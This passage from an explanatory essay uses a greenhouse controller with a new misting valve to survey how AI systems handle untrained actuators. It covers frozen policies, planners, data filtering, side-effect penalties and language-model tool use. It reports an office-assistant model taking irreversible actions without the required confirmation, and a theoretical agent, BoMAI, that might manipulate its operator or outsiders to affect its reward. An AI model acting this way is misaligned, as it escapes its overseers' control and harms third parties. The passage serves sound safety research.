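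Nayebi also allows random choices and limits an agent's average failure rate instead of its worst failures. An average limit suits real agents better, since every agent in the experiment failed completely at some goals. To handle hidden states, Nayebi has the agent bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. An agent that does well at these bets must keep in memory any differences in its past that call for clearly different bets. A controller that had to predict the cooling from its next ten openings would therefore need some record of how much it had already misted, even without a gauge.

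### Older and neighbouring theorems

People have cited a much older result for a similar conclusion. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two share a structure. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the typical example of a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature and responds to them.

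Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker result than their title suggests. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a fixed response to each state, and this set of responses is what counts as the model. The response could be the same in every state, so a controller that always leaves the vent open could count as a model of its greenhouse, although nobody could use it to predict the temperature. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Because this result concerns only possible interpretations, it doesn't provide a way to recover the true effects of an action.

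A more closely related paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), considers agents whose objective stays the same while their environment changes. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who must make good decisions at once, without experimenting. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that can cope with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its score. This is a stronger requirement than in the theorem about goals, because the agent must also have learned which variables cause which within a single moment.

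The theorem is about changes in the environment and doesn't cover the addition of a new valve. Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the agent's own decision, and their proof applies only to tasks, such as classification, in which the decision doesn't affect the environment. They expect that the second restriction can be lifted.

They also prove a converse. An agent with an accurate causal model needs no further data to find a good policy for any objective defined on the model's variables. If a system already had such a model of mist, temperature and water, it would plausibly need to learn only that its new output opens the valve.

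## What frozen policies do with actions they were never trained on

Suppose the greenhouse owner installs the misting valve and nobody retrains the controller. Its frozen policy contains no information about mist, so it can't reliably use the valve well. What the controller does on the next hot afternoon depends largely on how its engineers built it.

### Networks with a fixed list of outputs

Many policies are neural networks with one output for each action. The network scores each action on its list, and the controller carries out one of them. If the list contains only "open the vent" and "do nothing", the network cannot select "open the valve", so the valve stays shut whatever the weather. This is action confinement, because the valve is connected to the building but not to any action the policy can choose.

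Extending a policy's list of actions usually means retraining. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin et al., 2023) describes this limit in Algorithm Distillation, a method that trains a network on records of other agents learning. The network's last layer fixes the number of actions, so a larger set needs a new layer. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman et al., 2026) reports the same problem in networks trained to cross a maze, where the saved parameters no longer fitted the network after its output layer was enlarged.

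Not every policy chooses from a fixed list of actions. *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that writes its commands one byte at a time, up to 64 bytes, and sends the result to an environment that accepts or rejects it. Such a policy can already write a command that engineers will assign to a valve next year. Before training, every byte is equally likely, so the policy would produce a particular one-byte command one time in 256. Training then favours commands that earn reward. In a task that involved unlocking a door with a key, the successful test runs used only seven different commands. A command that did nothing during training would probably become rare, but a policy that picks its bytes at random could still send it.

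An engineer might instead connect the valve to an existing output. If the valve replaces the vent, the controller opens it above 28 °C and the mist cools the house. If it replaces the heater, the controller opens it below 18 °C, and it stays open because mist doesn't warm the house. The policy follows its old rule in both cases. Over a summer, the controller in the first case would look like one that was exploiting the valve, but it would fail the hot-pipe test because the frozen policy would keep opening the valve on hot afternoons.

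Rewiring a policy's actuators usually ruins its performance. Two of the methods Hoppe and colleagues tested normally crossed a maze with a score of about 9.6, but neither reached the goal within 100 steps when the researchers shuffled the actuators. Sinii and colleagues found that Algorithm Distillation also did worse when they reordered its actions, and that including reordered actions in its training did not fix the problem.

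### A new output with no training

Engineers could also add an output for the valve and leave it untrained. Consider a simplified controller that chooses one command at each step, and suppose that on a mild afternoon it gives "open the vent" a score of 2 and "do nothing" a score of 1. The new output starts with a score of 0. Many policies turn scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

P(action i) = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ),

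where the sum runs over all the available actions. Here exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the valve's probability is 1/11.11, or 9%. If the controller acts every ten minutes and the scores stay the same, it will open the valve about thirteen times a day.

The untrained valve's 9% probability depends on the arbitrary level of the trained scores, not on anything about mist. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −1 and −2 would have produced the same behaviour during training as 2 and 1, but would have given the untrained valve a probability of 67%. A controller that always takes the highest-scoring action would never open the valve with scores of 2 and 1, but would open it at every step with scores of −1 and −2.

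How often the controller opens the valve by accident can vary with the weather. On a very hot afternoon, the trained scores might be 6 for the vent and 1 for doing nothing, which cuts the probability of opening the valve to about 0.2%. The controller would then open the valve least often when mist would be most useful.

A new action is less arbitrary if its position on the list indicates something about its effect. One of the methods in the maze experiment picks a point on a numerical scale and searches the actions near it. In a maze where neighbouring actions had similar effects, it still scored 8.28 after Hoppe and colleagues added two actuators, compared with 9.58 before. It almost always failed with four extra actuators, and in a maze without that ordering it couldn't cope with even two. It probably coped with two in the ordered maze because the new actions' positions on the scale roughly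 indicated their effects.

### Planners

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, plans with rules that its programmers wrote. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and learned, by playing itself, to beat a world-champion program in each game. Before every move, it simulates many continuations, favouring moves that its network rates highly and that it hasn't yet tried often.

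AlphaZero searches about 80,000 chess positions a second, but every move it simulates comes from the coded rules of the game. If engineers connected it to a bell like the one imagined for AlphaGo, no simulated game would include ringing it. The design is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

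A greenhouse planner that relied on a hand-written equation for the heater and vent would likewise never include the valve in its plans. But if an engineer added a correct term for mist, a planner that compared every combination of controls could use the valve well at its next step, without any training.

MuZero, a later program, plans with a learned model instead of coded rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced it, says the program can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. The model takes an internal description of the situation and an action, and returns a new description and a predicted reward. Like any mathematical function, it returns an output for every input of the right form, even one unlike its training data.

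MuZero's searches already include illegal moves. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found simulated games of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, in which the program placed a stone on an occupied point. When the researchers decoded the model's internal states into images of the board, the images of these impossible positions were blurry.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how MuZero's predictions worsen away from familiar behaviour. The researchers trained MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the video game Breakout, then compared the predicted and actual rewards for every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. These sequences only recombined actions that had been available throughout training, so predictions for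 an entirely new action should be worse.

MuZero plays well despite these errors because its search favours actions to which the trained policy gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions. When He and colleagues removed this preference, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. The policy's output for a new actuator would be untrained, so the preference might keep the search from trying the new action or make the search try it first.

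Search can also magnify a bad prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a planner may repeatedly choose options whose value its model overestimates. Suppose the greenhouse planner's model happens to predict that opening the valve brings the house to 25 °C. The planner will open the valve whenever the house is hot, even if the valve releases hot water and makes the house hotter, because a frozen model isn't corrected when its predictions fail. If the model had happened to predict 40 °C, the planner would have kept the valve shut just as consistently. In both cases the planner acts on a prediction that isn't based on the valve's real effect.

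### Policies that read about their actions

Some researchers have designed policies to accept actions that did not exist during training. In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jain, Szot and Lim did this by giving the policy information about what each action does. Their main test was a physics puzzle in which an agent guides a ball to a goal by placing tools, such as ramps, fans and cannons, from a set of 2,111.

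The method first tests each tool outside the puzzle. A script launches a ball at the tool from various directions and at various speeds, and records the ball's path. One network compresses these recordings into a short list of numbers, called the tool's representation. A second network, the policy, takes the current state of the puzzle and the representation of each available tool, and gives each tool a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the greenhouse, but a new tool's score now depends on how that tool behaved in its tests. In each training episode, the policy gets a different random selection of tools, so that it can't rely on the same few.

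When new tools arrive, the first network converts their recordings into representations, which the policy uses without retraining either network. Jain and colleagues held out about a quarter of the actions for the final test. They also tried the approach on stacking 810 kinds of block, crossing a maze with 1,024 five-step moves, and recommending products from a set of 10,000. The approach handled unseen actions better than the alternative designs in all six of their main comparisons, three of which were versions of the ball puzzle.

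In a harder test, the policy trained with tools such as trampolines and cannons and then had to use fans and conveyor belts. Its performance dropped further, but it still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles. Its success rate fell gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones. Some failures came from misjudging which way a conveyor belt moved.

Jain and colleagues also measured how much training the recordings replaced. In one version of the puzzle, policies that learned the new tools from scratch needed about 3 million steps to match what the policy using the recordings achieved immediately. An ordinary trained network with a new final layer, like the greenhouse controller with its untrained output, needed more than 1 million.

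The quality of the information about a new tool also matters. Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, repeated three of the ball puzzles with only five to nine recordings per tool. With five recordings, the earlier method reached the goal in 3% of episodes of the simplest puzzle, and a new method that extracted more from the same recordings reached it in 23%. These results don't isolate the effect of poor information about new tools, because both policies had also trained on representations made from very few recordings, and the earlier method did badly even with familiar tools.

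Recordings of a new action can help a predictive model as well as a policy. *ShadowDancer* (2026) describes a model that generates game video in response to actions. After training the model, its developers used a game modification to add a new character with a two-handed sword, and recorded the character walking, turning and attacking. They passed the recordings through the frozen network that encodes actions, and the model reproduced the character's gait and sword swing on a map that wasn't in the recordings. A learned model's prediction for a new action therefore need not be arbitrary if the model can take in a demonstration of that action.

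For the greenhouse, someone would have to run the valve in a test house and record the results. A controller like the one Jain and colleagues built could then use the valve sensibly on its first hot afternoon. However, if the recordings covered only air temperature, they would again leave out the tank.

### Policies that learn from their own history

Headless-AD, which Sinii and colleagues proposed to fix Algorithm Distillation, needs no recordings made in advance. It labels each action with a random list of numbers and draws new labels at every training step, so the network can't learn what an action does from its label. The network has to work that out from a history of the system's actions, observations and rewards, which follows the labels of all the available actions in its input. The network then outputs its own list of numbers, and the system favours the action whose label is most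 similar to that list.

Headless-AD was trained on bandit problems with 4 to 20 actions, where each action gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. It was then tested on problems with 50 actions, without further training. Scores were scaled so that choosing at random gets 0 and Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, gets 1. Headless-AD scored 1.02, but only 0.55 when the list of available labels was left out of its input.

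A second test required the system to find an invisible goal on a grid using three-step moves. The system had trained on 50 of the 125 possible moves. Its success rate averaged about 87% across sets of familiar moves, unfamiliar moves and both together, and it typically tried dozens of different moves along the way. These are simple tasks, and Sinii and colleagues call for tests in more complex environments. They also warn that, because the model learns by trying actions, it might do something harmful before learning not to.

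The approach depends on having time to experiment. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) reports dropping a plan to use it in a robot explorer because each action immediately changed which actions were available next. Later systems extend this kind of learning. *Vintix II* (2026) covers continuous controls, such as how far to turn a joint, across many domains, and *VLRLA* (2026) applies it to robots that take instructions in words. Both aim mainly at new tasks, not new actuators.

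Headless-AD and the policy that reads recordings can use an unfamiliar action because their input includes information about it and training taught them to use such information. A language model that reads a description of a new tool is similar. The original greenhouse controller never learned to use such information. If the valve opens by accident, the thermometer registers the cooling, but the controller's rule responds only to the current temperature and can't connect the change with the valve.

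### Frozen weights and multi-step plans

The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* draws a much broader conclusion about safety from frozen weights. It argues that a network with frozen weights can't form new memories, and so can't carry out a plan with several stages "because it doesn't know which steps it already completed." If this were right, a frozen system with a new actuator could do only what a single, isolated response allows.

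A system often doesn't need to remember its completed steps, because it can observe their results. AlphaZero's weights don't change during a match, but it can prepare an attack over many moves because the board always shows how far the attack has progressed. A greenhouse controller with no memory could fill a tank and then start misting if it had a water gauge.

A frozen network can also carry information from one step to the next, as many do by keeping an internal state that changes as they run or by receiving a record of earlier events as input. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. They found that it stored intermediate calculations in its memory of past experience and retrieved them when choosing an action.

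*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) shows on a small scale that such a network can learn a route. The researchers trained a transformer on randomly generated nine-state environments, then gave it a three-by-three grid with a cliff, a kind of task it had never encountered. The transformer updated a policy held in its input 100 times while its weights stayed fixed. The final policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, compared with 4.50 for the best possible policy and 52.84 for random moves.

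The essay's claim does hold for a policy that receives only the current reading and has no memory. Suppose a good plan is to mist for ten minutes, wait ten minutes and mist again. If the thermometer shows 30 °C both when the policy should mist and when it should wait, the policy must do the same thing each time. The simple greenhouse controller has this limitation because it has no memory, and retraining it without adding memory would not remove the limitation.

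Headless-AD learned to use actions it had never encountered. This is a counterexample to the strict version of a narrower claim that a defender of the essay could make, that stored information lets a frozen system choose among its existing abilities but never gain new ones. But Headless-AD's way of learning came from training, and *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that such networks adapt by treating a new task as if it were one of the similar tasks they trained on. Headless-AD can also take in only a limited length of history and keep only a limited number of action labels fully distinct. If a greenhouse were similar enough to its training tasks, a frozen controller of this kind might learn within a few hot afternoons that the valve cools the greenhouse, but it would lose that knowledge as soon as someone cleared its history.

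## What ignorance of consequences prevents and what it does not

A system may not know that the misting valve is useful for cooling the house, or it may not know that the valve does harm by draining the neighbours' water. These two kinds of ignorance have very different results.

Consider a planner that opens the valve only if

G > w × H,

where G is the gain in reward it predicts, H is the harm to the neighbours it predicts, and w is the weight its objective gives to that harm. On a hot afternoon, mist might raise the chance of staying in range from 0.6 to 0.95, a gain of 0.35. Suppose that the neighbours' loss comes to 0.5 on the same scale and that w is 1. A planner that predicts both effects compares 0.35 with 0.5 and leaves the valve shut. If it predicts only the cooling, it compares 0.35 with 0 and opens the valve.

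| Predicts that misting cools the house | Predicts that misting drains the tank | If the objective counts the neighbours' loss (w = 1) | If the objective ignores it (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Opens the valve only by accident | Opens the valve only by accident |
| Yes | No | Mists on every hot afternoon | Mists on every hot afternoon |
| No | Yes | Keeps the valve shut | Opens the valve only by accident |
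| Yes | Yes | Mists only if the cooling is worth more than the water | Mists on every hot afternoon |

If the controller's world model leaves out the valve's use, G is zero and the controller can't exploit the valve, whatever its objective is. An untrained output may still open it by accident. If the model leaves out the harm, H is zero and the controller loses its only reason to hold back. It then behaves as if its objective left out the neighbours, even if its designers included them.

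A controller is therefore dangerous when its model includes the cooling from misting but omits the tank. Learning from reward tends to produce such a model, because the cooling changes the reward and the neighbours' loss doesn't. Modelling both effects doesn't protect the neighbours if the objective ignores the harm to them, and it can make things worse. The controller could then predict that the neighbours' watering leaves less water for misting, so cutting off their supply would serve its objective if it ever gained an actuator that could do so.

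*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that write and run code, uses the term "harmful success" for completing a harmless task while doing unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files. The success makes the damage easier to miss, just as a greenhouse owner who checked only the temperature record could conclude that the greenhouse was well run despite damage elsewhere.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) measured a similar problem in a small language model acting as an office assistant. Its instructions told it to ask the user before doing anything irreversible, but in 498 tasks it deleted things or sent messages 94 times without asking. Further training stopped this with familiar tools but only reduced it with the unfamiliar tools of an online shop. Marking irreversible effects in the shop tools' descriptions helped only a little, so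 missing information was evidently not the whole problem. In the formula's terms, a system needs a suitable w as well as an accurate H.

### Keeping systems ignorant on purpose

If an optimizer cannot exploit an actuator without knowing what it can be used for, developers might try to keep the optimizer ignorant. The engineer Eric Drexler explored this idea in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a 2015 report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed separating the capacity to learn from knowledge of any domain. Developers would begin with learners that had as little knowledge as possible, then give each one only the specialised knowledge its problem required.

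Language models, by contrast, learn from text about almost everything. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether developers could still keep them ignorant of one subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological weapons, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Without a list of possible answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions related to such weapons. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

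The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the withheld kind of text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. This is still a modest obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to collect good data than to run the training for longer.

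Filtered models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers used another AI model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the input. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this. But no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied text.

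This weakness matters a great deal for new actuators because they often come with instructions. An optimizer with a web connection can even look up the knowledge it lacks. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes a case in which a language model had to name the collection of novellas that marked Stephen King's major departure from horror. The model incorrectly answered the *Dark Tower* series without tools, but found the right answer, *Different Seasons*, with a web search.

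Filtering can have a much larger effect when it removes individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, withheld medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

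The gap can widen without the knowledge becoming harder to restore. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without any learning signal from positions in which the player was in check. One model put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check. Yet when there were at least two legal replies, the one it rated most likely matched the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned most of what makes a good reply from positions without check.

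When Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, the most advanced models needed less than 1% of the data needed to learn the skill from scratch, or 3% to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps without the restored signal. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the true one. Models that were better at everything else needed less data. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that must not model the basement because most facts are linked to many others, and these results measure the effect of such links.

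They also help interpret the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found. Marosi and Antal report that Rathi and Radford could restore medical performance with less than 0.2% of the original amount of training text. The attack in the biology experiment used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the original amount. It may have stopped too early, though the comparison is rough because the subjects and models differ.

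Other studies also found that filtered models can relearn what was withheld. In a model with 254 million parameters, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that strict filtering of biology withstood about 350 steps of retraining, and that an alternative method, which confines the knowledge to removable parts of the network, lasted just as long. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports no measurable gap on viral proteins once a filtered model had trained on the withheld data. Developers can make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted ordinary training with steps that suppressed medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as it would have needed after filtering alone.

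This suggests that withholding information about mist from the greenhouse controller could work well if the controller is frozen and nobody instructs it. It would do much less to delay a capable system that reads manuals or keeps learning.

### Broad knowledge and bounded tasks

Drexler (2019) later argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that safe behaviour doesn't always require ignorance. His example is machine translation. A good translation system needs to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, and developers have good reason to add more such knowledge. But the system still only turns one piece of text into another. Training for that task keeps its behaviour focused, however much it knows about the world.

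Drexler's translator example shows that broad knowledge is not enough to make a system dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what happens after someone adds an actuator, because a translator that only returns text is also limited in what it can do. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like translation in this respect, and warns that autonomous corporations using similar knowledge to pursue profit without restraint could create enormous risks.

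Drexler also argues that knowledge can directly support safety. A system that has read news, fiction, law and history could learn to predict which actions people would approve of, and developers could use those predictions to screen plans. In the greenhouse, such a model might predict that people would object to losing their water, even if the controller's objective did not include the neighbours. This would supply the missing H, but the system would still need a reason to act on it.

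Experiments on offensive language give some support to the idea that a system is better at avoiding harms it can recognize. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on some toxic text produced more toxic text at first, but developers could then reduce it more easily. These models also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Too much toxic text in the training data could reverse the benefit.

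With medicine, however, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse questions better than an unfiltered model did. To refuse a question about a drug, a model must recognize that the question is medical, but it need not know what the drug does. A greenhouse controller might likewise avoid much of the harm if it knew only that the valve draws on something shared and that it should ask before using it.

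O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. This fits the distinction between use and harm. A model can be rude without specialised knowledge, so removing rude text mostly makes it worse at recognizing rudeness. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs particular facts, and removing those facts from the training data prevents the model from being used to supply them.

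### Side effects and what a penalty must predict

A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made such negative side effects a standard research problem. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalize breaking it, but nobody can list every possible disruption. An objective that mentions only the box implicitly gives everything else no value, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a very small gain.

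This account attributes the harm to indifference, a w of zero. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) emphasizes ignorance instead. Agents act on models that leave out parts of their environment, as any model of a complex setting will. The greenhouse controller has both problems, and correcting only one would not save the tank.

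*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests penalizing change to the environment in general. Researchers disagree about whether this avoids the need for knowledge. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, maintains that an agent must understand the value of everything around it to avoid side effects. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2019), is a good test of that claim.

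The method gives the agent a set of auxiliary objectives, which serve only as a way to measure its effects. For each one, Qᵢ(s,a) is the most reward the agent could still collect under objective i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting slightly less. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|.

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where scale is the sum of the values for doing nothing and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Breaking a vase adds to the penalty because it changes how well the agent could pursue any objective involving the vase.

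Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In one, taken from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner. An ordinary agent took that route, and in another world it bumped into a person. An agent using the full version of the method avoided the side effects in all five worlds and still completed its task whenever it could do both. As few as five auxiliary objectives were enough, and these were random numbers assigned to states, with no indication that crates or people mattered.

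The guide's claim is therefore too strong. The agent didn't need to understand what anything was worth, but it did need to predict what its actions would affect. Its description of the world included the position of the crate, and it learned the auxiliary values over 6,000 practice episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. A version without a planning model failed in the world where the agent should leave its off-switch alone, because shutdown came a step or more later and comparing immediate effects missed most of the difference. Agents with a perfect model of the world could look further ahead, and the full method passed this test too.

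Suppose the greenhouse owner adds a water gauge and a single auxiliary objective, which gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with water in the tank. If rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, doing nothing with a full tank is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If opening the valve once empties the tank, opening it is worth 1. The penalty is the difference, 9, which becomes 0.9 when divided by the scale of 10. If misting earns one extra point of reward, the controller will keep the valve shut only if λ is above about 1.1.

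Without the gauge, the controller sees only temperature, so its model has no states that differ in water level. No auxiliary objective can then refer to the water, so emptying the tank adds nothing to the penalty.

Even with the gauge, the choice of objectives matters. If the tank takes fifty openings to empty, this objective does not penalize the first forty-nine, because the remaining water would last forever if the controller then stopped. Random objectives that value each water level differently would usually penalize earlier openings too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still requires the designer to supply the auxiliary objectives and a baseline action.

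Until the controller has learned or been given some information about a new actuator such as the valve, its auxiliary values for opening the valve are as arbitrary as any other untrained output. The penalty would therefore be least reliable on the first afternoon, when the owner knows least about what the controller will do.

### Indifference without ignorance

A system can also be harmless because it has nothing to gain from a harm it fully understands. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical agent, BoMAI, designed around this idea. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the remaining steps earn no reward. BoMAI tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, which is settled before anything it does can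 affect the outside world.

BoMAI would therefore gain nothing by seizing power outside. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would remain true even if BoMAI were omniscient. Its design removes the incentive to do so, whereas AlphaGo makes no threats because its model doesn't include their effects.

But BoMAI has to learn that outside events can't help it. Its experience would fit equally well with the theory that its reward is the number the operator enters and the theory that its reward is the number the computer stores. If it adopted the second theory, it might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the computer's memory.

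Cohen and colleagues try to rule this out by favouring world models that use little memory during an episode. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory and β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra units of memory reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so the favoured models treat the outside world as unchanging until the door opens. They can still fully update their representation of it between episodes, so BoMAI may know a great deal about the world.

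The researchers prove that, with a severe enough memory penalty, BoMAI will very probably end up planning with a model in which outside events can't raise its reward. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true model. It doesn't cover BoMAI's behaviour before that point, and no real computer could run the algorithm. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, accepts that an agent with well-informed plans about the outside world is potentially dangerous, but holds that an agent's belief that it can get no reward after the door opens is enough to make it unambitious.

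Indifference protects people from harm that would be a means to an end, but not from harm that is a by-product, as with the vase or the neighbours' water. BoMAI's sealed room contains such by-products during an episode, but the operator eventually leaves with BoMAI's advice. Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI has an incentive to make that advice convincing, and that the advice will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether it is.

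BoMAI's indifference also depends on having few actuators. If someone gave it a web connection, it could send a message early in an episode that persuaded a stranger to contact the operator before the episode ended. Outside events could then affect the current reward, and BoMAI's knowledge of the world would become useful for influencing those events.

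## How language-model agents use tools they have never seen

Suppose the greenhouse owner replaces the controller with a frozen language model and gives it the same narrow job. The model's knowledge is as broad as the text it trained on, and the narrow job doesn't remove any of that knowledge. The model also doesn't need a new output for the misting valve, because it operates every actuator by writing text.

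### From a description to a call

Programmers call a language model's actuators "tools". The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires each tool to have a name and a list of the parameters it accepts. Most tools also have a description in plain language. An engineer might name the valve's tool "open_misting_valve", give it one parameter called "minutes", and describe it as "sprays a fine mist into the greenhouse."

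A program around the model, called a harness, connects the model's text to the valve:

1. The harness puts the tool's name, description and parameters into the model's input, along with the owner's instructions and the latest temperature.
2. The model continues this text one token at a time. If the house is hot, it may write a call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each parameter, such as 10 minutes.
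3. The harness recognizes the call, checks its form and runs the code that opens the valve.
4. The harness adds the result to the model's input. The result could be a confirmation, a new temperature or an error message.
5. The model continues from the longer text, and either writes another call or finishes.

The model can write calls in the right format because its training included many examples, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026).

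Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, describe a tool by its name n, its documentation d, its parameters p and its executable code e. Given a request q, the model writes a text s with probability

P(s | q, n, d, p).

This formula does not include the code e, which affects the model only through the result of a call. Once the harness has run the call, its result is added to the other conditions. Before the first call, the model's prediction about the valve therefore depends entirely on the engineer's words and the model's training. If the plumber had connected the valve to a hot pipe, the first call would be the same. The next temperature reading would then enter the model's input and could change the second call through in-context learning.

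Engineers can add a tool while the system is running, and the protocol lets a server send a notice of the change. A language model could use the new valve to cool the house on its first attempt, unlike a network with an untrained output. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, which is a form of action confinement.

### Knowledge the model brings with it

Many tools are new to a model only in that it has never called them. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, note that in popular tests of tool use, the model has already learned from pretraining or documentation how to operate the tools. Their example is Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to explore the video game Minecraft. A new player has to discover that zombies drop rotten flesh, but GPT-4 had already learned this. Knowledge of one tool can also help with a similar one. *Toolcompass* (2026)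 suggests that experience of searching for products on Amazon should help an agent search for songs on Spotify.

Agents get some of this knowledge from tool names, and how much they rely on names appears to depend on their training. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested the effect of replacing a single tool's name, for example changing "search_map_coordinates" to "Tool_c3d8". The base model kept between 65% and 78% of its accuracy, depending on the tool. A version briefly trained to imitate examples kept only 32% with the worst-affected tool, while one trained by reinforcement learning kept more than 92% with two of the tools.

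Earlier knowledge can also interfere with the use of a new tool. Ronacher found that two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields to calls to an unfamiliar file-editing tool, although the edits themselves were usually correct. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 made this mistake about 20% of the time. Older Claude models did not make it. Ronacher suspects that the newer models were trained with Anthropic's own coding program, whose editing tool uses a different format and accepts extra fields. Anthropic doesn't publish enough about its training to settle this.

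### ScrambleToolBench

Researchers have to hide what a model already knows about a tool to measure what it can learn from using it. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) did this on a simulated computer server with 28 tools for jobs such as reading files, listing running programs and checking network connections. It replaced each tool's name with a random code such as "fn_efc8" and also disguised the parameters, the output labels and the words for success and failure. The model started with a list of codes and no parameters. If it called a tool with the wrong parameters, the error message listed the right ones.

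Each episode has five tasks, such as finding a scheduled backup job and extracting its log file, and allows up to 100 actions per task. A model completes an episode only if it solves all five. Toh and colleagues ran 15 models through 20 episodes in each setting. The table gives the share of episodes completed.

| Setting | Mean of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
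| Real names | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disguised names | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disguised, with some names reassigned between tasks | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disguised, with random failures | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
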